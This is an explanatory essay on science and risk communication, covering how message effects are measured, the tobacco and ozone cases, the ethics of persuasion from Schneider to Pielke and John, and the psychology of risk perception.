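# Persuasion in Science and Risk Communication: The Argument, the Evidence and the Case of AI Risk

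## What risk communication is and how its effects are measured

Risk communication is the branch of science communication that deals with possible harms. Examples include a flood warning, a leaflet about radon in cellars, and a doctor's talk with a patient about the side effects of an operation. Government agencies, companies, scientists, journalists and campaigners all practise it, usually because somebody must decide whether to move house, take a vaccine or ban a chemical. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s, and people worried about advanced AI have recently begun to draw on their work. The US National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) notes that few scientists have had any formal training in communication.

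### The basic terms

Science communication means conveying scientific findings to people outside the field. The National Academies committee defined it more broadly, as a purposeful exchange of information and viewpoints, which includes listening to the public as well as informing it. The National Academies' 1989 report *Improving Risk Communication* had already defined risk communication in a similar way. It distinguished the risk message, which goes one way from expert to layperson, from risk communication, which is the whole exchange around that message. By the report's unusual standard, risk communication succeeds when the people concerned understand the issue better and are satisfied that they know enough, within the limits of existing knowledge, even if they disagree with the communicator.

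Persuasion means deliberately trying to change what people believe, feel or do through communication, and it can be honest or dishonest. A doctor who tells a smoker the truth about lung cancer, hoping the smoker will quit, is persuading, and so is a salesman who lies about a car. The 2017 committee listed five goals that science communicators have: sharing the excitement of science, building appreciation for it, informing a particular decision, finding out what the public thinks, and influencing people's opinions, behaviour and policy preferences. The committee added that scientists disagree about how far they may go in pursuing the last of these.

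Framing is choosing which wording to use or which aspect of a matter to emphasize. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) gives an example in which the same payment looks worse than a losing gamble when labeled a "sure loss" and better than the gamble when labeled an "insurance premium".

The deficit model is the assumption that people reject scientific advice because they lack information, and that giving them the information is enough to make them accept it. The name comes from the model's critics, and hardly anyone uses it to describe their own view.

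### From supplying facts to studying audiences

Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traced the term "deficit model" to a draft paper that Brian Wynne, a British scholar of science and society, wrote for a 1988 workshop. Many people have since attributed the model to the Royal Society's 1985 report *The Public Understanding of Science*, in which a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer told British scientists that they had a duty to communicate with the public and must learn how. The report is less naive than its reputation suggests. Bodmer's group wrote that wider understanding would not automatically produce a consensus, and Nerlich found no clear endorsement of the deficit model when she searched the text, though one reader pointed her to a passage about "deficiencies in knowledge and understanding".

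*What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (Bauer, Allum and Miller, 2007) describes three successive views of the deficit in the public understanding of science (PUS). From the 1960s researchers looked for a lack of knowledge in the public, and measured it with quiz questions such as whether the sun goes round the earth. After 1985 the concern was the public's attitude, on the theory that people who knew more about science would like it more. In the 1990s critics argued that the deficit lay with the experts, who had mistaken ideas about the public and had lost some of its trust. A House of Lords committee took up this criticism in 2000. In the debate on its report (Hansard, 2001), a speaker for the committee wanted dialogue to replace one-way "public understanding". The Royal Society returned to the subject in 2026 and found that dialogue had become the normal model in Britain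 and that many of the problems of 1985 still felt relevant.

People who had to communicate about actual hazards went through a similar process, which Fischhoff describes as a series of hopes. Experts first believe that they need only get the numbers right, then that they need only share them, then that they need only explain them. When this fails, they compare the risk with others that people already accept, point out the benefits, try being nice, and finally make people partners. Fischhoff admits that this history is speculative, and he would keep the early steps, since partners still need correct numbers. The "mental models" approach, which came out of this work, shows what studying an audience involves. Researchers diagram what scientists know about how a hazard arises and how people can control it. They then interview laypeople about the hazard, compare the answers with the diagram, and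 write a message that addresses the gaps and errors they find.

In 2017 the National Academies committee described the deficit model as simple, appealing and often false. It argued that the science on a current issue is seldom settled and usually reaches people through organisations and media with their own purposes. People also weigh their values along with the facts when deciding what to do, and a text that suits one audience may fail with another. In *Evidence-Based Science Communication*, Jensen and Gerber (2020) argued that communicators should combine professional skill with the best available research, as evidence-based medicine asks doctors to do. They complained that there were almost no systematic reviews and that many conferences for practitioners treated anecdotes as equal to solid findings. But their diagnosis rests largely on their own experience, and they concede that little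 research bears on it.

### Six things a message might change

Whether a message worked depends on what the communicator wanted it to achieve. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, an Effective Altruism Forum guide for people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects), gives the example of a group that wants to "inform people about AI risk". That goal doesn't specify an audience or an action. The group could specify both by aiming to inform people so that some of them choose careers in reducing the risk, and someone could later count how many did.

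The possible aims form a rough ladder, from what goes on in one person's head to what a government does.

| Outcome | What researchers ask or observe |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Can people explain what the hazard is and how it arises? |
| Belief | Do they think the claim is true? |
| Concern | How much does it worry them? |
| Policy support | Do they favour a particular law or expense? |
| Behaviour | Do they test the house, sign the petition, change their vote? |
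| Actual policy | Does the law pass, and do officials enforce it? |

A message that achieves one effect may not achieve the next, because each depends on something more. A person can understand what climate scientists claim and think they are mistaken. Someone who believes them may still not worry if the harm seems far off or likely to fall on someone else. Fischhoff reports that experts and laypeople can agree on how many deaths a technology causes in an average year but disagree about how risky it is, possibly because laypeople give more weight to the chance of a catastrophe.

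People who are worried about a risk may still oppose the proposed remedy. Residents of a mining town can accept that the mine damages their health and still vote to keep it open. People have different interests and values, as *Improving Risk Communication* points out, so better understanding need not lead them to the same conclusion. Behaviour also depends on means, so even a perfect vaccination campaign will not get people vaccinated if they cannot afford it. Legislators also have to consider budgets, opponents and other business. If most voters favour a law but rank the issue twentieth among their concerns, a legislator has little reason to hurry. Researchers call this ranking the issue's salience.

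People also don't always climb the ladder in order. They take an umbrella because rain is forecast, though they hardly know how meteorologists predict it, an example from the discussion under Nerlich's essay. A government can make seat belts compulsory before most drivers want them.

An experiment that measures concern therefore can't be cited as evidence about votes or laws without a further argument, and there is little general theory to base one on. The political scientist Druckman reviewed research on persuasion across attitudes, behaviours, emotions and identity, and called it fragmented, with few findings that generalise.

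### How a message test works

Most research on science communication up to 2017 was descriptive or correlational, according to the closing chapter of *Communicating Science Effectively*. Correlations are a poor guide to a message's effects. Suppose a survey shows that people who have read about flood risk support building a flood barrier more strongly than others do. The reading may have persuaded them, or people who live by the river may both read more about floods and want the barrier more. A message test avoids this problem by randomly assigning what each person reads.

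Suppose researchers recruit 4,000 adults and randomly assign each of them to one of two groups. One group reads a short article about flood risk. The other, the control group, reads an article of the same length on an unrelated subject, or nothing at all. Because the assignment is random, the groups will on average contain equal shares of any kind of person, such as people who live near rivers or people who tend to be pessimistic. Everyone then answers the same questions about how likely a serious flood is in the next ten years, how much the prospect worries them, and whether they would support paying for a barrier. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would readily produce, the article is the likely cause. Some weeks later, the researchers ask the same questions without showing the article again. If the gap between the groups has closed, the article's effect was temporary.

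The meaning of a measured effect depends on how the experiment was run. A comparison with no article shows whether the message works better than saying nothing, which is little help to someone choosing between two messages. Participants who have just read an alarming text may guess which answers the researchers hope for and give them. If readers annoyed by the article refuse the follow-up, the two groups are no longer comparable. Participants also read what they are given, whereas most people outside the experiment scroll past. If one person in ten reads the article, a 2-point effect among readers shrinks to 0.2 points in the population.

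For reasons like these, the National Academies committee asked for field experiments, more realistic conditions, and more care over samples, which often consist of undergraduates or paid online workers. It also accepted that randomised designs are unlikely to be usable for studying effects on policy. Nobody can run a campaign in fifty randomly chosen countries and withhold it from fifty others, so evidence about policy effects has to come from combining several weaker methods.

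### What an effect size means

One team measures worry on a seven-point scale and another on a scale of 100. To compare them, researchers convert each result into an effect size, d:

d = (treated mean − control mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose worry about flooding is measured from 0 to 100, the control group averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and those who read the article average 52. Then d = (52 − 50) / 20 = 0.10. If the answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 54% of the readers lie above the control group's average, against 50% if the article had no effect. At d = 0.20 the share is 58%, and at d = 0.50 it is 69%. With a d of 0.10, the groups overlap almost completely, so nobody could tell from one person's answer which article they had read. Psychologists conventionally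 call a d of 0.20 small, 0.50 medium and 0.80 large.

Researchers report effects on yes-or-no questions in percentage points. If 50% of the control group support the barrier and 52% of the readers do, the article has raised support by 2 points, which corresponds to a d of only about 0.04. If all the adults in a country with 50 million of them read the article and the effect lasted, it would add a million supporters. That could decide a close referendum, but it would not change the result for a proposal that only a fifth of voters like.

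The 2 points are also a net figure. The article may have won over five people in a hundred and put off three. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2023) defines a different measure, the causal persuasion rate. This is the share of people who take an action if they receive the message, among those who would not take it otherwise. In the flood example, 50 people in a hundred would not have supported the barrier without the article. If the article put nobody off, it persuaded two of those 50, a persuasion rate of 4%.

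### Large samples, preregistration and megastudies

Detecting small effects requires large samples. With 500 people in each group, chance alone will often shift the difference in support by 3 points in either direction, and a difference must be about 6 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Researchers would usually miss a true effect of 2 points, and any significant increase they reported would be at least three times the true effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point rise from 50%, they need nearly 10,000 people in each group. For an effect of d = 0.10, they need about 1,600 in each group.

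Preregistration addresses a different weakness, selective reporting. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated plan that lists the outcomes, the comparisons and the sample size. Without a plan, a team that asks twenty questions can report whichever ones came out well. If the message has no effect and the answers to the questions are unrelated to one another, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Registration is a common standard in medicine, but Jensen and Gerber noted in 2020 that nobody required it of social scientists.

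A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many messages at once on the same outcomes. Messages from separate studies are hard to rank because each study has its own participants and questions, and the studies may be run in different years. In a megastudy, the messages share a control group and a questionnaire, and climate researchers have used the design to compare rival messages. Luck can still affect which message ranks first. If ten messages all had a true effect of d = 0.10, and 1,000 people read each, the best performer would on average show about 0.15 and the worst about 0.05 through luck alone. The remedy is to test the winner again on new people before building a campaign around it.

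## The argument that scientists should learn to persuade

Message tests can show which of two warnings works better, but not whether scientists should look for the better one. The argument that they should rests on five premises, four of which are empirical.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the public and by officials largely determine whether a risk falls. | Empirical | The tobacco and ozone cases below; "Getting evidence used by policymakers" |
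| Accurate information alone often fails to change those decisions. | Empirical | "How people judge risks and respond to fear"; "How far facts and arguments change minds" |
| The way a communicator builds and delivers a message makes a measurable difference. | Empirical | The sections on framing, climate messages, numbers and messengers |
| Scientists seldom use what researchers know about this. | Empirical | The surveys and interviews below |
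| Scientists can use it honestly. | Mainly ethical | The objections and the test below |

A scientist who accepts all five and wants people to act on a warning has a reason to study persuasion as deliberately as statistics. That reason may be weak if better wording adds only a point or two of support, since the scientist's time might be better spent elsewhere and a laboratory can hire a professional. The National Academies committee raised the broader concern that other methods may achieve the communicator's larger aim more effectively than communication. For example, opening a clinic on Saturdays may increase vaccination more than improving its posters. The committee added that many scientists assume good communication will change public attitudes, but that few researchers have tested this assumption.

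### Tobacco and ozone

In the early 1950s American and British researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. A few weeks later they ran a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, which promised to pay for research and told smokers there was no proof that cigarettes cause lung cancer. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how the industry kept this up for decades. An internal memo from 1969 contains the line "Doubt is our product". Cigarette companies funded respectable scientists, supplied journalists with experts who would argue the industry's side, and called for more research when governments considered acting.

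We can't tell from the tobacco companies' success how much their persuasive skill mattered. They understood that smokers wanted to hear they could go on smoking and that journalists wanted two sides to every story. Most of the scientists only published in journals, although health charities campaigned and the US Surgeon General's 1964 report was front-page news. But the companies also had a great deal of money, an addictive product and allies in Congress. Their task was easier too, since doubt is often enough to stop a law.

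A better clue comes from 1967 to 1970, when US regulators made broadcasters give airtime to anti-smoking messages and cigarette consumption per adult fell. Consumption rose again for a while after January 1971, when a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect and most of the anti-smoking messages also disappeared. This is only a correlation over a few years, but it is what one would expect if the messages had been working.

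Scientists had more success with the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. They published in *Nature*, then went to the press and called for a ban. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the phrase "ozone hole" made the loss easy for newspapers to illustrate. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs, and they later tightened the treaty to phase them out.

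A vivid image and an obvious harm, skin cancer, probably helped, as did economics. Spray makers could switch cheaply to other propellants. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out for international limits in 1986, when it had reason to expect it could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels were much harder to replace, and governments did far less in response to the warnings they heard about carbon dioxide in the following years.

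Both cases support the premise that public and official decisions determine how far a risk falls. They are poor evidence that skilful messages matter, because the tobacco companies also had money and the ozone campaigners were also helped by cheap substitutes for CFCs.

### What scientists aim for and what trainers teach

Fischhoff wrote his history of risk communication partly because he saw that every year some industry or institution discovered it had a risk problem and repeated that history from the start. Engineers who say nothing because the risk is low look secretive once it becomes an issue. If they then hand over raw figures, they look out of touch. Comparisons with familiar risks tend to annoy people living nearby, and one manual for chemical plant managers printed a table of them with repeated warnings, in capital letters, that using it could severely damage the user's credibility.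 Fischhoff says that training in how to speak helps, because an audience can mistake a nervous speaker for one with something to hide, but that a smooth delivery makes things worse if the content is poor. His history concerns industries and agencies more than university scientists.

In *Scientists’ Prioritization of Communication Objectives for Public Engagement*, Dudo and Besley (2016) asked 390 American university scientists to rate, from 1 to 7, five objectives for communicating with the public online. Defending science from misinformation scored highest at 5.96, followed by informing the public (5.88), exciting people about science (5.60), building trust (5.03), and tailoring messages to the audience (4.99). The last two were the objectives that Dudo and Besley considered most likely to do some good, though the scientists still rated both well above the midpoint. The amount of communication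 training the scientists had received made no detectable difference to any of these ratings.

The content of the training may explain why. *Qualitative Interviews With Science Communication Trainers About Communication Objectives and Goals* (Besley, Dudo and colleagues, 2016) draws on interviews with 24 people who run such courses in North America. The trainers thought that many scientists came because they wanted governments to act on the evidence. The courses taught them to be brief and clear, to know their audience and to tell stories. Increasing knowledge was the only objective that trainers regularly raised, even though many of them knew that it was unlikely to have much effect on its own. One called framing an "advanced-level" topic. A scientist can finish such a course able to explain sea-level rise without jargon, but without having considered whether the town council doubts the science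 or objects to the cost of a sea wall.

Scientists do not seem unwilling to learn persuasion. *American Scientists' Willingness to Use Different Communication Tactics* (Besley, Newman and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2018 survey of 516 scientists at leading US research universities. Each scientist rated four of eleven tactics. The table gives average agreement for six of the eleven, on a scale from 1 to 7.

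| Tactic | "I would be willing" | "It would be ethical" | "I had thought a lot about it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust one's way of speaking to connect with an audience | 5.86 | 5.88 | 4.69 |
| Frame the topic differently for different audiences | 5.73 | 5.66 | 4.80 |
| Make sure that people feel scientists are listening | 5.29 | 5.47 | 3.78 |
| Question the credibility of those who reject a consensus | 4.01 | 4.68 | 4.02 |
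| Spend a tenth of a project's budget on communication | 3.82 | 4.62 | 3.33 |
| Make people angry about a science topic | 2.74 | 3.57 | 3.03 |

Most respondents would be willing to frame a topic, but few would stir up anger. The last column is the most useful because it suggests that many had given these choices little thought before the survey.

Only 8% of the scientists approached completed either survey, and those who did were probably more interested in communication than their colleagues. Respondents who say they would be willing to do something also may not do it. The premise should therefore be that scientists appear open to persuasion techniques, but few have studied them and their courses rarely teach them how to choose an aim.

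The people who study science communication are partly responsible. *A scoping review on the connection between research and practice*, by Saladie, Llorente and Revuelta, found only 14 papers from 2013 to 2024 on how research and practice in the field relate, and 12 of them described the two as disconnected. The most frequently mentioned barrier was poor communication between researchers and practitioners. Some practitioners complained that the literature pointed out their mistakes without telling them how to avoid them. Fewer than half of Americans (45%) consider research scientists good communicators, according to a Pew survey cited by SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy.

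Besley, Dudo and Storksdieck, in *Scientists views about communication training*, found that scientists who believed that public engagement works and that the goal of the training is ethical saw the most value in training with a definite goal. In the 2018 survey, scientists were also more willing to use a tactic if they believed it was effective and, for nearly every tactic, if they believed it was ethical. Besley and Dudo (2025), in *Scientists’ public engagement goals*, surveyed 1,897 scientists in the United States and Canada and found that belief in a goal's benefit to society was the most consistent predictor of whether they gave it priority. Proponents of training therefore have a practical reason to answer the ethical objection, whether or not it is right.

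### The ethical objection

To manipulate people is to influence them by bypassing their judgement instead of informing it, which is possible without lying. Suppose a health official knows that more people will approve a programme if she describes it by the lives it will save than by the lives that will still be lost. The two descriptions are equivalent. If she picks the first because it gets her the answer she wants, the public's approval is partly an effect of her wording. She cannot answer a charge of manipulation by pointing out that every statement in her leaflet is true.

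She can reply, correctly, that she has to describe the programme somehow. Fischhoff notes that people often choose a frame simply because it is how they see the matter. But this does not entitle her to choose a frame for the result it produces, because she could give both figures.

Persuasion may also exceed the scientist's role. A hydrologist knows how often a river floods, but she has no special knowledge of whether a town should spend its money on a barrier or a school. If she uses her standing as a scientist to get the barrier built, she claims an authority on values that nobody gave her. Toomey and Elliott take this objection furthest in *Does science communication have its goals wrong?*, arguing that persuasion is the wrong goal for science communication altogether because disagreements about science are often disagreements about values. Someone who opposes genetically modified crops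 may know that they are safe to eat but want a different kind of farming. A parent who hesitates over a vaccine may be asking about one child with an unusual illness, while researchers have studied the average benefit. In the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities asked how many lives a lockdown would save and gave less attention to how it would affect schoolchildren. Scientists have also been wrong. They long rejected the idea that bacteria could cause ulcers, and skilful persuasion would have spread the error.

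Toomey and Elliott want communicators to aim at "scientific empowerment", meaning people's ability to use science for their own purposes and to question it. Williams-Jones (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, makes a related complaint about officials who value public trust because it gets people to comply. He argues that officials owe the public transparency whether or not it makes people comply.

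These arguments are strong against a scientist who wants to settle a question of values for other people, but weaker when the disagreement is about a fact. If a doctor has good evidence that a vaccine is safe for a particular child, and can see that the parents believe otherwise, she does not empower them by keeping her opinion to herself. Toomey and Elliott do not propose that health authorities stop making recommendations, only that they state the assumptions behind them. Their claim that persuasion also fails in practice can be tested against the experiments on facts and framing. Scientists who advocate policies may also lose credibility, though whether they do, and how much, has to be measured.

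### Schneider's double ethical bind

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the American climate scientist Stephen Schneider. In the summer of 1988 the United States had a severe drought and heat wave, and journalists kept asking whether the greenhouse effect had caused it. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, Schneider (1988) described what he called a double ethical bind. Scientists are bound by the scientific method to state every doubt, but they also want to prevent harm, and for that they have to reach the public. At the time this meant television, where a twenty-second item seen by 50 million people left no time for doubts.

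Schneider repeated the point to *Discover* magazine in 1989, in a passage that people have quoted against him ever since. He said that to capture the public's imagination, scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios", simplify, and make little mention of their doubts, and that each must then decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest. Critics usually left out his next sentence, "I hope that means being both." In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further and printed, as Schneider's own words, that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Critics now bring the same charge against some campaigners on AI risk.

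In his reply to Simon, published by the American Physical Society, Schneider said he had been deploring the way the media work, and he listed what he recommended instead. Scientists should look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. They should write at several lengths, from newspaper articles to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the caveats. They should tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a choice about values. When they give a probability, they should say whether it rests on data or on judgement. In his 1988 editorial, he had also said that scientists have a duty to admit their own values openly.

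This position is much more careful than the one his critics attacked, but parts of it are still open to question. The word "balance" suggests that scientists may give up a little honesty to be more effective, and Schneider only hoped that nobody would have to. The longer writings do not fully solve the problem either, since most of the 50 million viewers will never open the book, so the short version has to be honest by itself.

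### Advocates, brokers and the case against openness

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, approached the same problem by distinguishing four roles that a scientist can play. In the flood example, a *pure scientist* publishes research on the river and stays out of the debate. A *science arbiter* answers the council's factual questions, such as how high the water would rise in a once-in-a-century flood. An *issue advocate* argues for the barrier. An *honest broker* explains the consequences of building the barrier, relocating houses, improving insurance or doing nothing, and leaves the choice to the council. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke adds that the broker's commitment to clarifying the range of choice is what matters, and that brokers are sometimes unnecessary, for instance when rival advocates together already cover the options.

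Pielke mainly criticizes the *stealth issue advocate*, who argues for the barrier while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter, typically by saying "The science says we must build." On this view, a scientist may use persuasion as an open advocate but is wrong to hide the advocacy.

Neutrality is harder for the broker to achieve than it sounds. A reviewer in American Scientist traced Pielke's roles to two views of democracy, one in which scientists compete like any other interest group and one in which experts clarify the options for those who decide. The reviewer thought "guided democracy" would be a better name for the second. Whoever draws up the list of options has influence, and a broker who leaves out "do nothing" is to some extent persuading people to act.

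Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, denies in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, a duty that Schneider and Pielke both take for granted. Scientists may usually have good reason to be open, but on his view that reason depends on whether openness helps people to learn what is true, and sometimes it doesn't. People who think that good scientists never adjust or select data can become less well informed by seeing how scientists actually work. In 2009, for example, someone published private emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. In one of them a scientist mentioned a "trick" for plotting temperatures, meaning a neat method, and many readers took it for a confession of fraud.

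*Lying increases trust in science* gives this worry some support. It argues that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, so the surest way to be trusted would be to lie about bad news. The paper treats this as a problem and recommends teaching the public that science is fallible.

John's critics think he trusts the public too little. His argument reminded Moore (2018) of a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they would not tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, reads John as permitting experts to lie to keep the public's trust, and rejects that position as paternalism. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argues that John's position looks weak once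 one considers science journalism. Both sides can cite the East Anglia affair, in which a British inquiry found no reason to doubt the researchers' honesty but criticised them for not being open enough.

John is right that releasing more information can leave people with more false beliefs. That is a reason to explain the information or choose carefully what to say first, but a poor reason to deceive anyone. Scientists who deceive people for their own good have to keep the policy secret, and when it comes out, those people have grounds to doubt everything else that scientists have told them.

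### A test for honest emphasis

Any short message leaves things out, so a rule against omission is useless. A more practical test is to imagine that the listeners later learn everything the speaker knew that bears on their decision, and why the speaker chose those words. The emphasis was honest if they would say that the message gave them a fair idea of the matter. It was deceptive if they would say that the message led them to believe something false, or that it worked only because they did not see what the speaker was doing.

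To apply the test, the speaker first writes down what an ordinary listener will believe afterwards, which may differ from the literal meaning of the words. Fischhoff gives the example of "This chemical doubles your risk", which is true if the risk rises from one in a million to two in a million, but many listeners will picture a serious danger. The speaker then checks whether anything left out could change a sensible person's decision. Fischhoff describes work by Merz on an operation to clear an artery in the neck, in which only a few of the many possible side effects made any practical difference to whether a patient should have it. A surgeon can concentrate on those few as long as she does not hide the rest. Finally, the speaker imagines explaining the choice of words to the audience. The health official might find it awkward to say that she reported lives saved because people approve more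 readily when they don't think about the deaths.

Researchers can test part of this directly by showing the message to a sample of people, asking what they now believe, telling them what the message left out, and seeing how many change their minds.

The summer of 1988 is a hard case because the scientist had twenty seconds and the most natural answers were all flawed. If he said, "This is the kind of summer that global warming will bring," he would be making a defensible forecast, but viewers would conclude that global warming had caused the drought. Schneider knew that the immediate cause in May and June was a displaced jet stream, which had sent the storms north into Canada, and that a colleague suspected unusually cold water in the Pacific. Viewers who learned this later could fairly complain. Schneider also feared that climate scientists would lose their credibility after one cold, wet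 summer.

The cautious answer, "No single summer proves anything," is true, and most scientists would feel safe giving it. But many viewers would conclude that scientists saw no cause for concern, when the scientist on the screen thought an unprecedented change of climate was probable by the middle of the next century. They could complain about that too. A caveat can mislead people as badly as an exaggeration, so a scientist who relies on caveats to protect his reputation is not necessarily being honest with them.

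Schneider's own answer was to compare the weather to dice. He said greenhouse gases would replace some of the cold faces with hot ones, and nobody can tell from a single throw whether the dice are loaded. Viewers conclude that hot summers will become more common and that this one may or may not be a sign of it, which is roughly what he believed. The metaphor passes the test if he makes clear that the loading is a prediction. In 1988 scientists still disagreed over whether they had detected the loading in the temperature record, so he would have needed to add "we expect", which fits within twenty seconds.

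## How people judge risks and respond to fear

A speaker who wants to predict how listeners will interpret a warning needs to know how people judge risks. In the 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began to study this in Oregon by asking people to rate hazards on numerical scales, an approach called the psychometric paradigm.

### Why experts and laypeople disagree

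Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *Rating the Risks* how three groups of laypeople and one group of professional risk assessors ranked thirty activities and technologies by the risk of dying from them. The table shows five of the thirty, with 1 as the riskiest.

| | League of Women Voters | Students | Business club | Risk experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
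| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year, so they seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. The laypeople's ratings followed the death tolls only loosely, partly because they also considered how many people could die in an unusually bad year. When the researchers asked them how many people nuclear power would kill if the next year were disastrous, nearly 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths and over a quarter expected at least 100,000.

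A federal study had estimated that the worst credible reactor accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. That estimate doesn't settle who was right, because *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes a review committee that was certain the study had understated its margins of error. The experts also numbered only fifteen, and few of them can have known much about all thirty hazards.

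Few of the thirty hazards can cause a disaster, so fear of disaster could not explain the other disagreements. The researchers therefore had people rate each hazard on nine more scales. Six covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well scientists understand it, how well the people exposed understand it, how far care or skill can prevent harm, and how new it is. The other three covered whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and whether a mishap is likely to be fatal. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every undesirable quality.

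In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. People's ranking of the thirty risks had changed little (the rank correlation was 0.83).

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 3.86 |
| Controllable by the person exposed | 2.19 | 4.41 | 3.52 |
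| Kills many people at once | 5.97 | 4.10 | 2.01 |
| Dreaded | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.49 |
| Likely to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 3.19 |

Cars kill or injure far more people each year than nuclear power does, but drivers choose to drive and believe they can avoid a crash. X-rays also involve radiation, and in 1980 Slovic and colleagues considered their risks similar to those of nuclear power. They suggested that people dread nuclear power stations because they associate them with nuclear weapons.

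Several of the nine scales overlap. For example, people tend to think they can control the risks they take voluntarily. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that accounts for such overlaps with a few underlying dimensions, yields two here. Dread combines lack of control, catastrophe, likely death and gut fear, while unfamiliarity combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding. In 2013 the two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the average ratings. Nuclear power was still extreme on dread but had fallen to tenth of the thirty on unfamiliarity.

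That 84% describes differences between hazards after averaging over people, so it can't explain why one person fears nuclear power and her neighbour does not. The two dimensions also differ in how well they predict perceived risk. Hazards that people dread score as riskier in both studies. In 2013 the more unfamiliar hazards scored as slightly less risky, probably because old, well-understood ones such as handguns and smoking ranked near the top. But newer hazards scored as riskier when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight qualities constant. These results are fragile because they rest on only thirty hazards, and they only weakly support the common belief that people fear whatever is new.

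Perceived risk also did not predict how much the 2013 participants wanted each risk reduced. They rated handguns the riskiest item, but on average they considered the current risk from handguns about acceptable, while they wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer. In 1978, people had generally wanted the biggest reductions in the risks they rated highest. A campaigner who has convinced people that something is dangerous may therefore still have to convince them that the danger is greater than they should tolerate.

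### Judging risks by what comes to mind

Most people do not know the statistics for a hazard, so they estimate the risk. One shortcut is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In a 1973 experiment, they read out lists of names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and asked whether each list contained more women or more men. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, which were easier to remember.

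The shortcut usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Slovic and colleagues told people how many Americans died in motor accidents each year and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. People knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated dramatic deaths and underestimated undramatic ones. They thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, and that homicide killed about as many as stroke. Disease actually killed about 15 times as many people as accidents, and stroke killed 11 times as many as homicide.

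Newspapers had similar biases. Two American papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost a hundred times as many people. The more deaths the papers reported from a given cause, the higher people estimated its death toll, even after the researchers controlled for the true figures. This correlation could mean that coverage shapes what readers believe, or that editors print what readers already find important.

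Availability also leads people to overlook risks. In another experiment, students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. For some of them, the diagram left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. These students should have raised the share for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47% to cover the missing causes, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with some 15 years of experience did almost as badly. A flood engineer who lists three ways in which a barrier can fail may likewise lead the council, and herself, to think there are hardly any others.

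The reverse can happen when the listener has never thought of the danger. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a nuclear waste store by explaining why each way it could leak is improbable. His audience may remember mainly how many ways there are. A speaker can't honestly avoid this by keeping quiet about the possible leaks, but can say early on how likely it is that any of them will happen.

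The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. Purchases of earthquake insurance similarly jump after an earthquake and then fall as memories fade. Nobody remembers a hazard that has never occurred, so people have to draw on films, analogies and whatever experts can help them imagine.

### Judging risks by feeling

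A second shortcut is to consult one's feelings. Psychologists call the good or bad feeling that comes with thinking of something "affect". People use the affect heuristic when they judge how risky or beneficial a thing is by that feeling. This would explain why people who think a technology very useful usually also think it safe. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a study of attitudes to AI, calls this pattern consistent across fields from gene technology to carbon capture. But across real technologies, risk and benefit ought to rise together if anything, because highly beneficial ones can be dangerous or safe, while society tends to ban those that are dangerous and useless.

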